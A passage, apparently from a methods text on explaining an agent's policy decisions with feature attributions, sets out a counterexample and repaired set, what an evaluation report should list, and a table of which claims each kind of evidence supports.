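| Counterexample | Starting state (1,0,0): the switch is on, but both sensors read 0 and the policy stops |
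| Random baseline | 1 of the 15 possible pairs passes (6.7%) |
| Repaired set | $x_1$ and $x_2$ at step 1; one of the two selected elements survived |

For a neural network, the report should also name the verifier and its time limit, the source of the background data, and the noise floor of the scores. It should list timed-out queries separately, since they count as neither passes nor failures. For motor commands, it should also state the largest change that still counts as the same action.

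The conclusions should go no further than the evidence.

| Evidence | Claim it permits | Claim it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample | The selected features do not fix the actions | The selected features have no influence |
| A verifier's proof | The selected features fix the actions for all admitted inputs | Every selected feature is necessary |
| 299 random draws without a change | With 95% confidence, the actions change in less than 1% of cases under that sampling distribution | The selected features are sufficient |
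| A repaired minimal set | The set is sufficient and has no removable feature | The original scores were right, or no smaller set exists |
| A partial formal attribution | Features with positive scores belong to a minimal sufficient set | Features with zero scores are irrelevant |
| A reachable contrast | The agent would act differently in that state | The changed features alone explain the original action |
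| A positive responsibility score | Some change involving the feature alters the action | The top-scored features are sufficient together |
| A user study | People preferred the explanation, or predicted the agent better with it | The explanation is correct |
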